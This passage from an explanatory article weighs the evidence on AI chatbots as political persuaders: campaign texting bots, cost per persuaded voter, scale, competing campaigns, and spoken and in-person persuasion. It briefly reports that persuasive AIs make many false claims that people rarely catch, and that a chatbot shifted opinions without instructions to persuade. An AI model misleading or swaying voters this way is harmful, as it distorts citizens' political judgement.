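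Campaign chats can also use much shorter messages than the trials did. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin assistant, has its bots write a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question, because its chief executive thinks the era of the long political text is over. In the trials, the AI was more persuasive than people with replies of about 300 words, and its lead over coached debaters disappeared when it was limited to human length and speed. A bot that writes one sentence at a time may have little advantage over a good volunteer, though it still answers faster. The Wisconsin assistant also drew only on material from the group that hired it, which limited how many facts it could offer.

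Recipients also know that a political group has texted them. In the disclosure experiments, telling people about a chatbot's persuasive purpose roughly halved its effect. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the US and UK to imagine a campaign contacting them through a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and reports a penalty both for trying to persuade and for using AI. Imagined messages are weak evidence of how people respond to real ones, but paid studies leave this problem out entirely.

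Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting people's attention the hard one. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, likewise expect that most people will keep consuming little political news however widely AI spreads, and that lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will remain difficult. These are forecasts, but the reply rates in Wisconsin are consistent with them.

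### What does a persuaded voter cost?

Campaigns care about the cost of each changed mind, because an advert that reaches 50 times as many people may also cost far more. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated this cost for chatbots and conventional adverts in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*.

The first two studies were survey experiments with 10,417 people in total. In one, participants chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or watched a three-minute video in which a teacher argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. In the other, a newer Claude model was no more persuasive than campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds.

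The team then put a price on reaching people outside a survey:

cost per persuaded voter = cost per person reached ÷ lasting effect on each person

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Chatbot, people recruited on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |
| Chatbot, Meta advert offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
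| Chatbot, Meta advert with no payment | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |

*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) summarises the version published in 2026, in which the top of the chatbot range is $75 per persuaded voter. A "persuaded voter" here is one extra person who supports the policy, so the estimates don't directly measure votes for a candidate.

The chatbot's price advantage over adverts depends heavily on how much of each one's effect is assumed to survive in the real world. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners what share of an advert's effect in a survey would survive. Their answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The team used the lowest figure, 1%, for adverts and assumed that chatbots would keep 100% of their effect. If adverts kept 2%, they would cost $50 per persuaded voter, and most of the chatbot's price advantage would disappear.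 At the median of 14%, adverts would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

The researchers acknowledge that this treatment is lopsided. The 1% figure is cautious because campaign effects in the field are often minimal, but the same caution would apply to chatbots. In the transcripts, the Prolific participants were more willing to engage with the chatbot than people who arrived through Meta. The Meta costs are also based on everyone who typed at least one message. Of the 102 people who accepted the $1 offer and typed something, 73 typed at least twice, and counting only those 73 would raise the cost from $53 to about $73.

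The result also depends on the price of adverts, which the researchers put at $50 per 1,000 views, an estimate from people who had worked on the 2024 election. Google's figures were $2.70 to $8.10. At those prices, adverts would cost about $5 to $16 per persuaded voter even with the harshest discount. The cost comparison is therefore best read as a case in which nearly every uncertain assumption favours the chatbot, and even then chatbots cost half to three quarters as much as adverts.

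Chatbots were also harder to scale. The $1 offer reached 8,253 Meta users and produced 73 conversations of at least two messages, a rate of 0.9%. Prolific has about 110,000 active US users, so chatbots that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500 people.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared four newer models, all from 2025, with a short video advert on the same immigration policy. The models raised support by an average of 20.3 points, and the advert raised it by 13.5. If that ratio held weeks later, the chatbot prices would fall by about a third, to between $32 and $49. But better models don't solve the problem of getting people to start a conversation, and this experiment again required participants to see the advert or talk to the chatbot.

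### What a per-conversation comparison leaves out

The trials compare one AI conversation with one human conversation, so they don't measure the AI's greatest practical advantage, which is that it can hold many conversations at once. One person holding 14-minute conversations one at a time would need about 2,300 hours to complete 10,000. The Wisconsin group completed that many in less than three weeks, according to Deseret News (2026). Doing the same with human persuaders would have taken about 20 people working full time, provided that voters replied during working hours.

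AI's saving in labour matters about as much as its lead in persuasion. In Chen and colleagues' unpaid Meta campaign, finding each participant cost $3.63 and running the chatbot cost about $0.05, for a total of about $3.68. If a human persuader earned $15 an hour, or $3.50 per conversation, the total would be about $7.13 at the same recruitment cost.

| | Finding the person | Holding the conversation | Total | Effect | Cost per point |
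|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $3.63 | $0.05 | $3.68 | 13 pp | $0.28 |
| Human | $3.63 | $3.50 | $7.13 | 7 pp | $1.02 |

The AI is about 3.6 times cheaper per point of opinion change. Roughly half of that advantage comes from its lower running cost, which a comparison of 13 pp with 7 pp doesn't include. So AI could make two-way conversations worthwhile for campaigns that can't afford to staff them, even if adverts remain the cheaper way to reach most voters.

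Campaigns have had very cheap ways to reach voters before, but low cost doesn't help if the contact has no effect. J-PAL's *Do Robotic Calls from Credible Sources Influence Voter Turnout or Vote Choice?* summarises a field experiment in which recorded campaign calls, costing about $0.05 each, changed neither turnout nor support for the candidate. A recording can't answer questions, so the experiment provides little evidence about how persuasive chatbots are.

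General-purpose chatbots avoid the recruitment problem because people come to them. Hundreds of millions of people use one each week, and Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that 10–15% of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections. If a chatbot moved that group by one percentage point, the average effect on all voters would be 0.10 to 0.15 pp, about the same as the AI conversation in the invented example. Tappin's argument about exposure would then be a reason to worry about chatbots rather than dismiss them.

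But no campaign controls what these chatbots say, and their developers don't normally instruct them to persuade anyone. In the UK experiments, researchers told the models to argue a side, so the results can't be applied directly to someone who asks a chatbot about a ballot measure. The chatbot could still have some persuasive effect, as a recent experiment with spoken conversations suggests.

### Rivals and people the voter trusts

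Each person being persuaded in the UK trials heard from one advocate, and nobody argued the other side. In an election, a voter who has talked with one party's bot may also see the other party's adverts and discuss both with a colleague.

The trials didn't test whether persuasive effects add up when people hear both sides. If they do, two equally persuasive AIs arguing opposite sides would cancel out (+13 pp and −13 pp), and an AI facing a human would gain 13 − 7, or 6 pp. An AI would then give one side an advantage only if the other side didn't have one too. The effects might not add up if the second advocate finds the voter already committed, or can point out errors in what the first one said. Having errors pointed out could hurt an AI in particular, because it makes far more claims than a human, some of them false, and persuadees rarely spotted the false ones on their own.

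Most of the change in opinion faded within months, so a conversation shortly before a vote would matter more than one several months earlier. Rival campaigns have the same reason to concentrate their efforts at the end, so AI persuasion would face the most competition in the period when it should work best.

It is unclear whether both political sides will use AI equally. In October 2025, Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* predicted that most of the adoption would be on one side, which could give that side a systematic advantage. People in the industry told Javaid in July 2026 that Republicans were adopting AI faster. Nobody had a reliable count, however, and the Wisconsin group was aligned with the Democrats.

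Voters also hear from people they already trust, and the trials did not test persuaders like these. Hackenburg and colleagues note that text messages between friends, or between doctors and their patients, can be unusually effective.

### Voice, video and face-to-face conversation

An AI's lead could be smaller in speech than in text. The debaters typed a little over 30 words a minute, but people talk at about 150, so a human could speak a 300-word reply in about two minutes, the same as an AI talking at a normal pace. If the AI's lead came from producing more text than a human could type, speech would remove most of it. The AI might still fit more facts into each minute, but that wasn't enough for the slowed-down version to win in text.

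Experiments with spoken AI haven't tested this, because they had no human persuaders.

- Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had 616 people talk aloud with a language model about feminism. The model argued for it, argued against it, or took no assigned side. Opinions shifted in favour of feminism even with the model that had no side to argue, which suggests that a chatbot can move opinions without instructions to persuade.
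- Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, found that GPT-5 changed opinions more in spoken debates than in a control conversation about an unrelated topic. Only 24 people took part by voice, and they could read a transcript as they talked.

Human persuaders could also benefit from being seen and heard, through rapport or visible sincerity. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two large studies that suggest the benefit may be modest. One found that political messages are only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and the other found that skilled, nonjudgmental listening didn't make video conversations more persuasive. Neither study compared a human with an AI.

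The biggest gap in the evidence is face-to-face conversation, where human persuaders have their best record. In *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026) call in-person deep canvassing the "gold standard" for lasting change on polarising topics, but too expensive for many campaigns. They tested a chatbot version on prejudice against transgender people. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues compared an AI-led deep canvassing conversation with one about smartphones, among 1,108 US adults. Prejudice fell by 0.12 standard deviations, or about 3 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. The experiment didn't include human canvassers, so it can't show whether they would have done better in person.

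### Who would gain from a persuasive AI?

Hackenburg and colleagues think that AI persuasion could concentrate influence or spread it more widely, and possibly both.

Influence could concentrate among the organisations that use AI. Corporations, governments and large campaigns already spend heavily on persuasion, and they could replace paid persuaders with something cheaper and more effective. This depends on them having better access to AI than their rivals. The evidence on how much the choice of model matters is mixed. In the first of Chen, Kalla and Le's experiments, the best model raised support for the immigration policy by 22.4 points and the weakest by 18.8, a smaller gap than that between the weakest model and the advert. In the second, with newer models, the averages ranged from 11.8 to 18.7 points. Rich campaigns can also reach more people, so they could keep their advantage even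 if everyone had the same model.

Influence could also concentrate among the companies that build the models. Even if every campaign had equal access, a developer could decide which positions its model will argue for. Influence would concentrate this way only if a few developers controlled the most persuasive systems and chose to use that control. There was little sign of this in Chen, Kalla and Le's experiments, where the chatbots argued the side they were given in virtually every conversation, with one exception in which Claude discussed both sides. But the experiments covered only the minimum wage and college tuition for immigrants, and a developer could be stricter about other subjects or change its policy later.

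Small charities and grassroots groups could gain instead, because AI can do persuasive work they could never have hired people to do. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the US think tank AEI, predicts that the barrier to entry will fall for campaigns with few resources. Nyhan and colleagues also expect some of AI's largest political effects among groups with less capacity, but through producing content and monitoring people rather than persuading them. They are also concerned about states building their preferred narratives into AI.

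A cheap chatbot helps a small group less if the group still has to pay to reach people. In Chen and colleagues' Meta campaign, the chatbot accounted for about 1% of the cost of each conversation, and advertising accounted for the rest. A local charity with 5,000 supporters on its mailing list would benefit more than a new group with none, because supporters are more likely to answer than strangers.

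Citizens might also end up better informed, since the AI persuades mainly by giving them information. That depends on whether the information is accurate, whether people can absorb dozens of claims in 15 minutes, and what the conversation replaces. An AI that gets a fifth of its claims wrong could still leave voters better informed than a misleading advert, but worse informed than a careful newspaper article.
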